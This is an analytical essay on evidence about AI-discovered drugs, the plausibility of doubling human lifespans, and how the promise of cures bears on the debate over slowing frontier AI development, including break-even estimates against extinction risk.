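Intismeran, a cancer vaccine from Moderna and Merck, has the strongest result in patients, although AI had a smaller part in it. After surgeons remove a melanoma, the companies read the tumour's DNA, and an algorithm chooses up to 34 mutations that the immune system might recognise. Moderna then makes mRNA with instructions for building the mutated protein fragments, to train the patient's immune cells to attack any cancer left behind. This is the closest yet to the personal vaccine that Larry Ellison described at the White House.

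Moderna's chief executive announced on 19 August 2026 that the vaccine had succeeded in Phase III, calling it "an extraordinary milestone" (Bancel (2026), in *IR Insights*). The detailed results came out in October. Steinzor (2026), in *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%*, reports that all 1,137 patients were assigned Merck's immunotherapy Keytruda, with a random two-thirds also assigned the vaccine and the rest a placebo. Half the patients had been in the trial for more than two years.

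| Result after two years | Vaccine and Keytruda | Keytruda alone |
|---|---|---|
| Alive with no return of the cancer | 82.2% | 70.0% |
| Alive with no spread to distant organs | 88.5% | 80.2% |
| Severe side effects from treatment, at any time | 14.2% | 13.4% |

Of every 100 patients who received the vaccine, about 70 would have been well after two years even without it, another 12 were well because of it, and 18 relapsed or died. The vaccine made no difference in the first six months, while patients were receiving their doses. After that it cut the risk of relapse or death by 58%, as one would expect if the immune system needs time to respond.

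The vaccine intismeran prevents relapses in one kind of cancer, but it is too early to say whether it helps patients live longer. The companies report a favourable trend in survival. In an earlier, smaller trial, Merck (2026) found that deaths were about 53% lower with the vaccine after five years, but the confidence interval ran from an 83% reduction to a 35% increase. Some patients who avoided a relapse may be cured, but doctors won't know for many more years.

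Moderna's shares fell 21% after the October release, even though Gardner (2026), in *Moderna, Merck shares fall on eagerly anticipated cancer vaccine results*, thought the vaccine had met expectations. Analysts raised more substantial doubts. One bank asked whether giving immunotherapy before surgery might work as well for less money, and another warned against assuming that the vaccine would work in other tumours. The companies are running nine mid- and late-stage trials, including three Phase III trials in lung cancer, so there will be evidence on other tumours.

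We can't tell how much of the benefit came from AI, because the doctors compared the vaccine with a placebo, not with a vaccine whose mutations were chosen by a simpler method. Primack and Rychlewski describe this use of AI as decision-making for individual patients more than drug development. That seems right, although making a different vaccine for each patient would hardly be practical without software to design them.

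Moderna first gave the vaccine to patients in 2017. Nine years later, it has yet to win approval, even though it works well, two rich companies backed it, and doctors could measure relapse instead of waiting for deaths.

### Zasocitinib and the argument over what counts

Zasocitinib, from the Japanese company Takeda, may soon be reported as the first approved AI drug. It is a daily pill for psoriasis, a disease in which the immune system causes scaly patches on the skin. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that relays inflammatory signals. The FDA has given it a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

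The evidence that zasocitinib works is very good. Takeda tested it in nearly 3,000 people in Phase III. One trial compared it directly with Sotyktu, an approved pill from Bristol Myers Squibb that blocks the same enzyme. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, against 13.9% on Sotyktu (Stein Gold (2026), in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*). Stein Gold led the trial, so she isn't a neutral judge, but a rival's drug is a much tougher comparison than a placebo. Zasocitinib is a better treatment but not a cure, since patients have to keep taking it and nearly two-thirds of them still had some psoriasis at week 16.

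News outlets widely called zasocitinib an AI-designed pill. IntuitionLabs traces it to two American companies, Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger, which began work on its target, TYK2, around 2016. Their main tool was free energy perturbation, which uses the laws of physics to calculate how a small change to a molecule will affect how tightly it binds to a protein. Unlike AlphaFold or Claude, this method doesn't learn from data. It belongs to the same tradition as the calculations behind Merck's eye drug dorzolamide in the 1980s and 1990s, but uses far more computing power. A computer didn't discover the target either. Bristol Myers Squibb was also working on TYK2 and won approval for Sotyktu in 2022.

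Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is partly a matter of taste. If it does, we can expect the first approved AI drug in March, about eleven years after the project began; otherwise, the first may not come until the end of the decade. Either way, its success shows that a better-designed molecule can bring patients a large benefit when the biology is already understood, which Koller's image of keys for the wrong locks makes easy to forget. It doesn't help with Alzheimer's, where nobody is sure what a drug should target.

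### REC-994, a signal that faded

Recursion, which took over Exscientia, uses AI to study images of cells. It found one of its first drugs, REC-994, by searching existing compounds for one that would make diseased cells look healthy again. AI therefore helped match the compound to a disease, cerebral cavernous malformation, but didn't design the compound. In this disease, clusters of abnormal blood vessels form in the brain and can bleed.

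In September 2024 Recursion announced the results of a Phase II trial. According to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025), the drug was safe, but there was little evidence that it worked, and the company's shares fell by more than 10%. Recursion pointed to a hopeful sign in the brain scans, where the abnormal clusters had shrunk in 50% of patients on the high dose and in 28% of those on placebo.

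With only about 20 patients in each group, a gap that large would appear roughly one time in six even if the drug did nothing. In May 2025, Recursion dropped REC-994 and two other drugs in trials, and its shares fell again, by nearly 17%.

Rentosertib's lung measurements come from groups almost the same size as Recursion's. They are somewhat stronger evidence than Recursion had, but of the same kind, and the two cases together are a good reason to wait for the results of the 320-patient trial before celebrating.

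Recursion has since had better results with REC-4881, which it licensed from Takeda after its AI identified the drug as one that might help people with familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited condition that fills the bowel with growths that can turn into cancer. After 13 weeks the growths had shrunk by a median of 43%, and in most patients they stayed smaller for 12 weeks after treatment stopped. The company could evaluate results from only 12 patients, and there was no placebo group.

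### Isomorphic Labs, which has money but no trial

Isomorphic Labs has the strongest technical pedigree in the field but has yet to announce a test of a drug in a person. Hassabis founded the company as a DeepMind spin-off in 2021. It raised $600 million in March 2025 and another $2.1 billion in May 2026. One tracker estimated that the second round made up about 87% of venture capital for AI drug discovery in the first half of 2026, so the field's record investment mostly reflects investors' confidence in one company.

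Hassabis first said that Isomorphic would have drugs in clinical trials by the end of 2025. At Davos in January 2026, he moved the date to the end of 2026. In late July, IntuitionLabs could find no named drug candidate and no FDA permission to start a trial. Isomorphic has no results yet to classify as a cure or a treatment.

A one-year delay is ordinary in this industry. Haque and colleagues found that the median AI company took 6.5 years from its founding to its first Phase I trial, and Isomorphic won't reach that age until 2028. But the delay has come in preclinical work, where AI is supposed to save the most time, and Isomorphic has more money and better models than almost any rival.

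### Too early to judge, or too slow

There are two ways to read the lack of an approved AI drug. The first is that the drugs are too young. Exscientia's was the first to enter human trials, in January 2020, and at the average pace of 10.5 years even a successful drug from that month would win approval only in mid-2030. Most of the others started later. If the 117 drugs in the ASCO study do no better than average, about

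117 × 0.079 ≈ 9

of them will eventually be approved, most of them in the 2030s. Someone who expects AI to double the success rate should expect about 18. Having none in December 2026 is consistent with either number.

The argument that it is too early to judge needs an end date, because otherwise people could use it to excuse any result. An analyst told Fortune in September 2025 that the next 12 months of data would be critical. The vaccine and psoriasis results came out in those months, but work on both drugs began before the present wave of AI companies, and rentosertib had only just entered Phase III. A fairer date is about 2032. If only one or two of the 117 have been approved by then, the argument will be hard to maintain.

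The second reading is that promoters of AI promised speed, and patients have seen very little of it. Roland reports that developing a drug from start to finish took as long in 2025 as at any point in the past decade, because companies took longer to enrol patients and left longer gaps between trials. AI companies have done little about either problem. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor who spoke to Primack and Rychlewski, fears that AI in drug development will stay "surface level", helping with statistics and paperwork. The expensive part is opening hundreds of hospital sites, negotiating with each one and finding patients for it.

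Insilico's rentosertib is the best counterexample. The company saved perhaps two or three years before human trials. Phase I began in early 2022, so if Phase III succeeds and Chinese regulators approve the drug in 2029, the human stages will have taken a little over seven years instead of ten and a half. That would be a real gain, but part of it would come from running a small trial in one country, in a disease that worsens measurably within a year.

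The two readings can both be right because they concern different questions. Too few AI-derived drugs have finished Phase II to know whether they work better than others. Today's AI has clearly not made drug development much faster overall, because it has shortened the work before trials but the trials take about as long as they did. This record doesn't refute Amodei's forecast, which concerns a more powerful AI.

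The record also shouldn't much change an estimate of about 17% for ending a major disease within ten years. We would expect a few good treatments, one disappointment and no approvals by 2026 whether or not heart disease will be rare in 2036. Rentosertib's Phase III result will be more informative, because AI picked its target, and sceptics say AI can't yet choose targets well. A clear success would be good evidence against them, but we would learn less from a failure, since about four in ten drugs fail in Phase III anyway.

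## Whether lifespans could double

Amodei's essay also lists a "doubling of the human lifespan" among the results of the compressed century, which is a different claim from ending diseases. He argues that because life expectancy rose from about 40 years to about 75 in the 20th century, it would be "on trend" for a compressed 21st century to double it again to 150. He thinks the earlier rise is a precedent for the size of the change, though he accepts that the treatments would have to be different because the earlier gains came mostly from preventing early deaths.

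The projected lifespan depends on how one extends the trend. Amodei extends it as a ratio, and another rise in the same proportion would take lifespan from 75 to about 140 years. Adding another 35 years, the size of the previous gain, would take it only to 110.

### Where the first doubling came from

A life expectancy of 40 didn't mean that people were old at 40. If 30 of every 100 babies die at about age 2 and the other 70 live to 56 on average, life expectancy is

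0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 56 = 39.8.

Saving all 30 children would raise the average lifespan to 56, even if no adult lived longer, but a country can make this gain only once.

Much of the real rise in life expectancy came from fewer deaths among the young. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) breaks down the gains in Switzerland by age. Between the generations born in 1900 and 1938, life expectancy rose by 0.52 years with each birth year, and 0.30 of that came from fewer deaths before age 20. For people born between 1939 and 2000, fewer deaths before age 20 add only 0.08 years with each birth year.

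Very few people in rich countries die young. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) puts American life expectancy at 79.0 years in 2024. This is period life expectancy, which is how long newborns would live on average if they faced that year's death rates at every age. It doesn't predict how long babies born in 2024 will live. It would rise to 79.7 if nobody died before 20, and to only 84.7 if nobody died before 65.

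### What ending one disease would add

To estimate how much a cure would add to life expectancy, statisticians recalculate it as if nobody died of the disease and every other risk stayed the same. *The price of curing cancer* uses this method for Germany. The published gains are surprisingly small for Japan (*Analysis of Sex, Age and Disease Factors Contributing to Prolonged Life Expectancy*), Slovakia (*Potential gains in life expectancy by eliminating deaths from cardiovascular diseases*) and Liangshan, a poor prefecture in China (*Analysis of death causes of residents in poverty-stricken Areas in 2020*).

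| Disease removed | Population | Years added at birth |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Japanese men, 1995 | 3.8 |
| Cancer | Japanese women, 1995 | 2.8 |
| Cancer | Liangshan, 2020 | 1.8 |
| Chronic ischaemic heart disease | Slovakia, 2012–2014 | 3.6 |
| All heart disease | Liangshan, 2020 | 2.8 |

The gains are small because most people who die of cancer or heart disease are already old and would die of something else within some years. The average also understates how much a cure would help the people who need it, because it includes everyone who would not have died of the disease. If a quarter of a population would have died of cancer and the average gain is three years, each person saved gains about twelve.

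### More than nine halvings

An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. Halving everyone's death rate would therefore give each person the risk of someone eight years younger, and add about eight years to the average life. Heart disease, cancer, Alzheimer's, suicides and drug overdoses together cause about half of American deaths, so if all four groups of disease in the roadshow video disappeared, life expectancy would rise to about 87.

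Amodei's doubling would add 75 years, which takes

75 / 8 ≈ 9.4 halvings,

or a cut in the death rate at every age by a factor of 2^(75/8), about 660. About 6% of Americans in their early 80s now die each year. After a cut that large, their risk would be about 1 in 10,000, the same as a ten-year-old's today. During the whole 20th century, American death rates, adjusted for age, fell by about two-thirds.

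This is only an approximation. Starting from today's 79 years, death rates would have to fall by a factor of about 470. Between their early 50s and early 90s, Americans' death rates double about every 7.5 years, slightly faster than under the rule. At that pace, adding 75 years would require cutting death rates by a factor of about 1,000. The largest uncertainty is the death rate at 130, which is unknown because nobody has ever lived that long. Some demographers think the yearly risk of death levels off at around 50% after about age 105. If so, cutting death rates by a factor of about 40 might be enough, though that is still far beyond anything medicine has achieved.

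Slowing ageing itself would be much more effective. A 30-year-old American has about a 0.13% chance of dying within a year. If that risk never rose, the average 30-year-old would live for almost 800 more years. If the risk doubled every 35 years instead of every eight, the average person would live to about 150. Because cures for individual diseases can't double lifespans, Amodei's promise depends on slowing ageing to about a quarter of its present speed, or repeatedly reversing it.

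### Olshansky's case and the replies

The best-known argument against such forecasts comes from S. Jay Olshansky, a public health researcher in Chicago. In 1990 he predicted that average life expectancy was "highly unlikely" to exceed 85. In 2024 he and three colleagues published *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* in Nature Aging. By radical extension they meant gains continuing at last century's pace of about three years per decade, which is much slower than the pace in Amodei's forecast.

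Olshansky and his colleagues studied deaths from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries where people live longest, plus Hong Kong and the United States. Gains in lifespan had slowed almost everywhere, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. Even in Hong Kong, the researchers expected only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 to reach 100. They also calculated that if the earlier pace of gains had continued, about 6% of Japanese women would live to 150. Olshansky said he hoped readers would find this ridiculous, but that doesn't show that a treatment yet to be invented couldn't work.

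The paper makes an exception for treatments that slow ageing. In a passage quoted in Healio's *Advances in life expectancy have slowed* (2024), Olshansky's group write that more than 15% of women and 5% of men could reach 100 in most countries only if drugs slow ageing. Amodei also thinks slowing ageing is necessary, so he and Olshansky's group disagree mainly about whether AI can find a way to do it.

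Critics pointed to this gap. A researcher interviewed in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits for now* said that past data show how low death rates can go with current medicine, but not whether they will ever go lower. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, published in January 2026, adds that many people thought progress was over in the 1960s, when medicine had nearly beaten infectious disease, but deaths from heart disease then began to fall steeply. It also notes that parts of Spain, Italy and Switzerland are still making gains. These are good reasons to doubt a fixed limit, but the advances against heart disease kept life expectancy rising by only a few years per decade.

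Newer data mostly support Olshansky on the trend. Andrade and his colleagues used six methods to forecast how long people born in 23 rich countries between 1939 and 2000 will live. In the leading country, each birth year used to add 0.46 years to the average life. They forecast that each will now add between 0.22 and 0.29 years, and that no generation in the study will reach an average of 100. Some of the methods would have underestimated past gains, but not by enough to explain the slowdown. Even if death rates fell twice as fast as forecast, gains would still be slower than before.

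There has been even less progress among the very old. World life expectancy at age 100 rose by only about 0.4 years between 1950 and 2023, according to Economics from the Top Down's *The Human Lifespan Probably has an Upper Limit … and Why That’s Good* (2026), though the figures are uncertain because centenarians are rare.

In a footnote, Amodei defends his extrapolation by arguing that smooth trends are always made up of very different parts, so human scientists would probably have found some way to continue this one. That guess would be reasonable if the trend had not already slowed in the countries where people live longest. Anyone who expects lifespans of 150 years therefore needs evidence about ageing itself.

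### What has worked in animals, and in three people

Researchers can slow ageing in animals. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* recounts that silencing a single gene nearly doubles a worm's life. Amodei cites drugs that lengthen rats' maximum lifespan by 25 to 50%, and turtles that live for 200 years. Bowhead whales, which are mammals, probably live as long. *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* (Blagosklonny, 2021) makes a similar argument from experiments with diet, genes and the drug rapamycin.

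These results show that biology allows long lives, but they are weaker evidence that a drug could give an adult human a long life. Whales and turtles evolved their long lives over millions of years, through changes to many genes. Treatments also seem to extend life less in animals that already live longer. Of two long experiments with underfed monkeys, one found that they lived longer and the other did not. Even if the best result in rats carried over fully to humans, the average lifespan would rise from 79 years to about 118.

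Partial reprogramming is more ambitious, because it aims to make old cells young again. Shinya Yamanaka shared a Nobel Prize in 2012 for showing that four genes can return an adult cell to an embryo-like state. A cell that goes all the way back stops doing its job and may form a tumour, so researchers now try to stop partway. In one experiment, very old mice given three of the genes lived about 18 more weeks instead of nine. That doubled their remaining life but lengthened their whole life by only about 7%.

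The first human trial began in June 2026, when Life Biosciences (2026), a Boston company, gave its treatment ER-100 to a patient with optic nerve damage. ER-100 uses the same three genes and leaves out the fourth, the one most closely linked to cancer. 红星新闻's *全球首个细胞“返老还童”人体试验取得阶段性成功* (2026) explains that doctors inject the treatment into the eye, and the patient then takes an antibiotic every day for eight weeks to switch the genes on. In October the company reported on its first three patients, all with glaucoma. The treatment appeared safe, and two of the patients showed early signs of better vision, according to Park's *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (2026). A safety committee has since allowed a dose three times as large for the next group.

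This is a first, but results from three patients with no comparison group can't show that the treatment works. People often do better on a visual field test the second time because they have practised. The eye is also small and easy to reach, whereas a treatment for ageing would have to reach nearly every organ without causing cancer in any of them over many decades. Researchers plan to follow the patients for up to five years, according to Veeva's *Evaluating ER-100 for Safety in People With Glaucoma*.

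In 2025, OpenAI and Retro Biosciences reported that an AI model had redesigned two of Yamanaka's proteins to work much better on cells in a dish. Nobody has yet shown that the new versions help an animal live longer.

### Buying time for the next treatment

Optimists can rely on a series of treatments rather than one that adds 75 years. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) argued that modest success in extending life would probably lead to much larger gains. If a treatment gave a 60-year-old 20 more healthy years, scientists would have those 20 years to invent a better one. Once research adds more than a year of remaining life every year, people who keep getting the new treatments need never die of old age. Amodei uses the same idea, though he thinks people may reach that point only after lifespans reach 150, and he warns that it may not be biologically possible.

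The logic is sound, but each new treatment would have to arrive on time and deal with whatever kills people at ages nobody has yet reached. Olshansky compares this to a game of Whac-a-Mole in which the moles come up faster the longer people live. Life expectancy rose by at most about 0.3 years per year in the 20th century, mostly because fewer young people died, so that record is poor evidence that research on the old could add more than one year per year.

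Earlier forecasts of this kind have done badly. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that life expectancy would pass 100 by 2019. He pointed to the same near-doubling from about 40 that Amodei cites. Life expectancy in 2019 was about 73 worldwide and 84 in Japan.

De Grey's most testable forecast, made in the mid-2000s, was that within about ten years scientists could probably triple the remaining lifespan of two-year-old mice with a year left to live. No laboratory has reported doing this. He had made the forecast conditional on about $100 million a year in funding, which he never received, so it is a less clear miss than Kurzweil's. His more famous claim, that someone who will live to 1,000 has already been born, can't be disproved for centuries. Both men now expect research to reach escape velocity in roughly the next ten years.

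Doubling lifespans by 2036 would require heart disease, cancer and Alzheimer's to almost stop killing people, so it can't be more likely than ending all three. The starting estimate for ending all four of the video's disease groups was about 1%, and the likelihood ratio of 4 for AI's recent successes raises that to about 4%. Doubling lifespans would also require control over ageing, which no one has shown in people, so a chance below 1% seems right.

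### What anyone could see by 2036

The oldest people alive are under 120, so nobody can turn 150 before the late 2050s, even with a perfect treatment. Amodei concedes in another footnote that people might have doubled the human lifespan within his 5 to 10 years without yet knowing it. Olshansky and the biologist Steven Austad have bet on whether anyone born by 2001 will live to 150, with a deadline of 2150.

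Death rates would respond much sooner. Of 1,000 Americans in their early 80s, about 60 die within a year. If a treatment made their bodies eight years younger, only about 30 would die, and a trial could quickly detect the difference. Period life expectancy would also jump as soon as enough people had taken the treatment, because it is calculated only from current death rates.

A treatment that slowed ageing without reversing it would be harder to recognise. If people started it at 50 and then aged at a quarter of the normal speed, their death rate at 60 would be about half the usual rate. An excellent drug against heart disease and cancer might lower the death rate nearly as much, so researchers couldn't distinguish the two treatments from ten years of data.

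For this reason, Amodei thinks a reliable biomarker of ageing, a measurement that a drug can improve only by slowing ageing, may matter most. This would be a surrogate endpoint, so researchers would have to show that it predicts how long people live. They would also need to check whether the added years are healthy. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*, a September 2026 review, reports that American men gained 4.5 years of life between 1990 and 2016 but spent about a quarter of the extra time in poor health.

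The earliest clear answer would come from experiments on mice. Mice usually live for two to three years, so if AI found a treatment that doubled the lifespan of healthy, ordinary mice, researchers could know within about six years. The treatment might still not work in people, but optimists and sceptics could both look for such a result before 2036.

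## How the discount changes the balance of risk and benefit

The size of the discount matters to more than investors because people who argue about slowing AI down often appeal to the promised cures. In September 2026, Amodei called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman also supported pacing, but some other technology leaders objected (Huamani, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). If AI really is about to cure most diseases, a slower pace means that some patients will die waiting, and the number of these deaths depends on how much of the promise is true.

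### The case that delay kills

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, made this case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and called deaths that AI could have prevented, had it been allowed to exist, "a form of murder". He thought AI could find new cures and prevent deaths from pandemics, car crashes and friendly fire.

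Economists had long made a similar argument about drug regulators. Newspapers can show the victims of a bad drug that a regulator approves, but nobody can name the patients who die because it takes two extra years to approve a good one. Some writers call these patients an invisible graveyard. The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for more caution, sums up the AI version of the argument as the belief that "the biggest risk would be going too slowly", and disputes it. Amodei writes in his September essay that his father died of a disease for which doctors found a cure a few years later.

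Amodei's call for a slowdown drew quick replies. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, spoke at the same San Francisco conference and advised, "Run as fast as you can" (Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026)). Other advocates of AI argued that slowing the frontier would delay life-saving medicines. Primack and Rychlewski answered that rhetoric "is no substitute for results". That is a fair reply to anyone who says today's AI is already saving patients, but the advocates were mostly talking about what stronger AI would do, and today's results can't settle that.

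Andreessen is right that people will die if AI that could have saved them arrives late. But if AI might also kill people, we have to compare those deaths with the deaths that rushing would cause, and calling the deaths from delay murder doesn't help us do that.

### The case against hurrying for the sake of cures

Emilia Javorsky is a physician who works at the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Javorsky (2026) argues that companies use the promise of cures to deflect criticism. Any rule that might slow them down, she writes, "becomes unconscionable when cancer cures hang in the balance". She thinks the promise is mistaken because a shortage of intelligence is not the main obstacle in medicine. The Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About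 Curing Cancer* lists the obstacles she considers more important: the complexity of biology, poor data and bad incentives.

Her own example is cancer of the oesophagus, which killed her father. The five-year survival rate was 20% when she looked it up during his illness and 21.9% fourteen years later, although medicine had many brilliant researchers throughout. But she goes too far when she says that growing knowledge has hardly affected deaths from cancer, because the American death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, has fallen by about a third since 1991. Her example also doesn't prove that far more scientists, who were also cleverer, would achieve nothing more.

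Javorsky also objects to where the money goes. The National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget was $7.2 billion, or 1.3% of the $540 billion she expects private investors to spend on superintelligence in 2026. But an investor who stopped paying for data centres would probably not give the money to a public cancer agency, so a slowdown would help cancer research in this way only if someone also decided to fund more of it.

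Emma Pierson, an AI professor whom Amodei once mentored, has more to gain from a quick cure for cancer than most people. She is 35 and carries a mutation that gives women a one-in-four risk of breast cancer by age 40. In The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, she writes that she still hopes for delays in AI because she thinks society isn't ready for stronger AI. She also doesn't expect it to cure cancer soon, so she thinks she would lose little by waiting. If she believed the promised dates, she would be giving up much more by preferring a delay.

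Amodei believes the predicted dates but still wants to slow AI development. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he had called the risks of AI "the only thing standing between us" and a very good future (Amodei). On this view, safety work is part of developing the cures.

Pierson's essay gives a good example. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked the model from answering most basic biology questions because it feared that people might use the answers to make biological weapons. For a time, this made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than the weaker models before it. Days after the release, Anthropic withdrew the model altogether following a government order, and restored it only in July. Anthropic would not have needed such a broad block if it could have told cancer researchers from terrorists more reliably. But safety work takes time, and patients die during that time,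 so we should ask how much a year of delay would have to improve safety to be justified.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose the promised cures, taken at face value, would prevent 40 million deaths a year, about two-thirds of all deaths in the world. If slowing AI by a year delays all the cures by a year, 40 million people die who would otherwise have lived. The slowdown may also make it less likely that AI will wipe out humanity. With 8.2 billion people alive, the two effects balance when the chance of extinction falls by

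40 million / 8.2 billion = 0.0049, or about 0.5 percentage points.

If we take the promised cures at face value, a year's delay is justified only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.5 percentage points. Someone who discounts the cures by 90% expects them to prevent only 4 million deaths a year, so their threshold is about 0.05 points.

Some proposals involve much longer delays. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to put off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If it would otherwise arrive in 2028, that is a delay of 12 years.

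| Length of delay | Break-even fall in extinction risk, cures at face value | The same with a 90% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.49 points | 0.05 points |
| 2 years | 0.98 points | 0.10 points |
| 12 years | 5.9 points | 0.59 points |

Nobody knows the chance of extinction. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the typical answer for extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, according to Fortune (2026). Critics have pointed to the survey's low response rate, and the answers were guesses, but 5% is a convenient figure for comparison. If the risk is 5% and the promised cures are counted in full, a 12-year delay could not be worth it, because even removing the entire risk would save fewer lives than would be lost to the delay. If the cures are discounted by 90%, the delay would be worth it if it removed about an eighth of the risk.

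The discount may not change whether a short delay is worthwhile. Amodei writes that even an extra year or two, well used, could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". If a two-year delay halved a 5% risk, it would remove 2.5 percentage points, more than twice the reduction needed to break even when the promised benefits are taken at face value. So he can consistently expect cures within ten years and want to slow down.

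The calculation treats every death as equal, although extinction would kill children along with the old. If each person saved by a cure lives another 12 years, and the average person alive today has 40 years left, a year's delay means losing 480 million years of life and extinction means losing 328 billion. The break-even figure for a year's delay drops from 0.49 to 0.15 percentage points. If the cures also stopped ageing, the figure would return to about 0.5, because extinction would then take those extra years from everyone alive.

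Counting future generations lowers the figure further. About 130 million babies are born every year. If humanity would otherwise last another thousand years with births at that rate, extinction would also prevent 130 billion births, and a year's delay would be worth it if it reduced the risk by 0.03 percentage points. Philosophers disagree about whether people who are never born lose anything.

The calculation also counts only deaths. For a cure for depression, it includes the suicides prevented but not the enormous amount of suffering relieved. It also leaves out harms from AI that don't kill people. Demsas (2026), in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, is not very convinced by the arguments about extinction but worries about what AI may do to jobs and schools, and concludes that the rewards had "better be worth it". A year's delay could prevent some of the harm to jobs and schools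 even if it had no effect on extinction.

### When a pause delays cures by less than a year

The calculation assumed that slowing AI by a year delays every cure by a year. The actual delay depends on why the cures are slow to arrive.

Suppose that researchers need five more years to collect the patient data that would reveal the cause of Alzheimer's, and that an AI able to find the cause in those data will exist in two years. If companies pause for a year, the AI will exist in three years, still two years before the data are ready, so the pause does not set Alzheimer's patients back. A backlog of drug trials has a similar effect. If hospitals can test 100 new drugs a year and 300 are already waiting, a year without new candidates shortens the queue to 200, but the hospitals still test as many drugs as before.

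But a pause can do significant harm even when trials are slow. If a new drug can go straight into trials, discovering it a year later means that patients get it a year later, whether the trials take one year or fifteen. People who call trials the bottleneck often overlook the difference between trials taking a long time and drugs having to wait for trials to start.

For the same reason, doubting only the dates doesn't reduce the number of lives lost to delay. Someone who expects all the promised cures in 2056 instead of 2036 should still think a year's delay would lead to 40 million deaths, unless something other than AI determines when the cures arrive.

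There is some evidence that drug candidates will queue for human trials. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 80 drug industry insiders, AI was cutting the time and cost of work before human trials by as much as 70%. If companies produce candidates that much faster and hospitals don't expand their trials, the queue will grow, and a pause in frontier AI will delay new treatments less. Robert Nelsen, a biotech investor, told Axios that the field needs more data about cells and populations, regulatory reform and eventually quantum computers, but he did not list more powerful general AI models.

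The queue argument wrongly treats all drugs as equally good. If a stronger AI would design a cure for pancreatic cancer, patients would lose a great deal from a year's delay, even with 300 ordinary drugs waiting, because hospitals would probably let the cure go first.

### Specialised tools and general systems

Javorsky would rather develop AI for particular medical problems than build superintelligence. Her main example is AlphaFold, which solved one well-defined problem. If tools like it produce most of the benefit, governments could slow the development of the most powerful general systems without losing many cures.

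Demsas points out that AI leaders envision different routes to a cure. Hassabis is thinking of tools like AlphaFold that speed up drug discovery. Amodei's route, as she describes it, relies on AI that trains better AI until it is "so capable it solves everything". Amodei also worries most about this process. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Those limits would restrict his route to the cures far more than Hassabis's.

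Doctors could also do more with the tools they already have. Nearly all women whose breast cancer has not spread are alive five years after diagnosis, compared with about a third of those whose cancer has reached distant organs, so finding it earlier could save many lives. The benefit is smaller than these figures suggest, because an earlier diagnosis starts the five-year count sooner even for a patient who doesn't live any longer. In a large Swedish trial, women screened with the help of AI had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, though chance could explain the difference. About a quarter of American adults are behind on recommended cancer screening, and doctors could remind them without a new AI model.

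The main reply is that general systems may be what medicine lacks. Specialised tools work best on steps where data are plentiful and the problem is clear, but those steps seldom delayed new drugs. Pierson, who does not favour haste, acknowledges that AlphaFold has not yet revolutionised drug development. Someone still has to decide which problem to solve, combine the results of many tools and plan what to do next. In Anthropic's protein-design test, Claude did some of this work.

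Greg Brockman of OpenAI has promoted the example of a man who treated his dog's cancer with a personalised vaccine. According to Demsas, ChatGPT didn't design the vaccine but helped the man find the right people, machines and techniques. One dog's treatment proves little about medicine, but it shows how a general AI system can help someone bring together the work of different specialists.

Both examples involve models that already exist, and a pause in building stronger ones would leave those models in use. The reply is therefore a better argument for using today's general AI in medicine than for rushing to replace it. It supports building stronger models quickly only if they can do medical work that today's models can't. The journalist Kelsey Piper expects AI to transform a great deal but doubts that language models will help as much with cancer, because so much of the work is hard to verify.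 If she is right, a pause would do cancer patients little harm, even if AI changes the rest of the economy.

### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones studied how much extinction risk a society should accept. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. A planner decides how many years to run the AI before switching it off for good and keeping the gains.

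Jones assumes that people value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. A 1% risk of death is then as bad as losing 6% of consumption, and growth of 10% more than makes up for it. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because a 1% risk of death is then as bad as losing 10% of consumption, which offsets the growth.

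How long the planner should run the AI depends on how quickly the satisfaction from extra consumption falls as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, the planner should run the AI for 40 years. People would then be about 55 times as rich if they survived, but the total risk of extinction would be 33%. If each doubling adds only half as much satisfaction as the one before, the planner should stop after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a total risk of about 4%.

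Those results concern wealth alone. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that in Jones's work, people should accept far more risk if AI also lowers mortality. An extra year of life, unlike a second car, isn't worth less to someone who is already rich.

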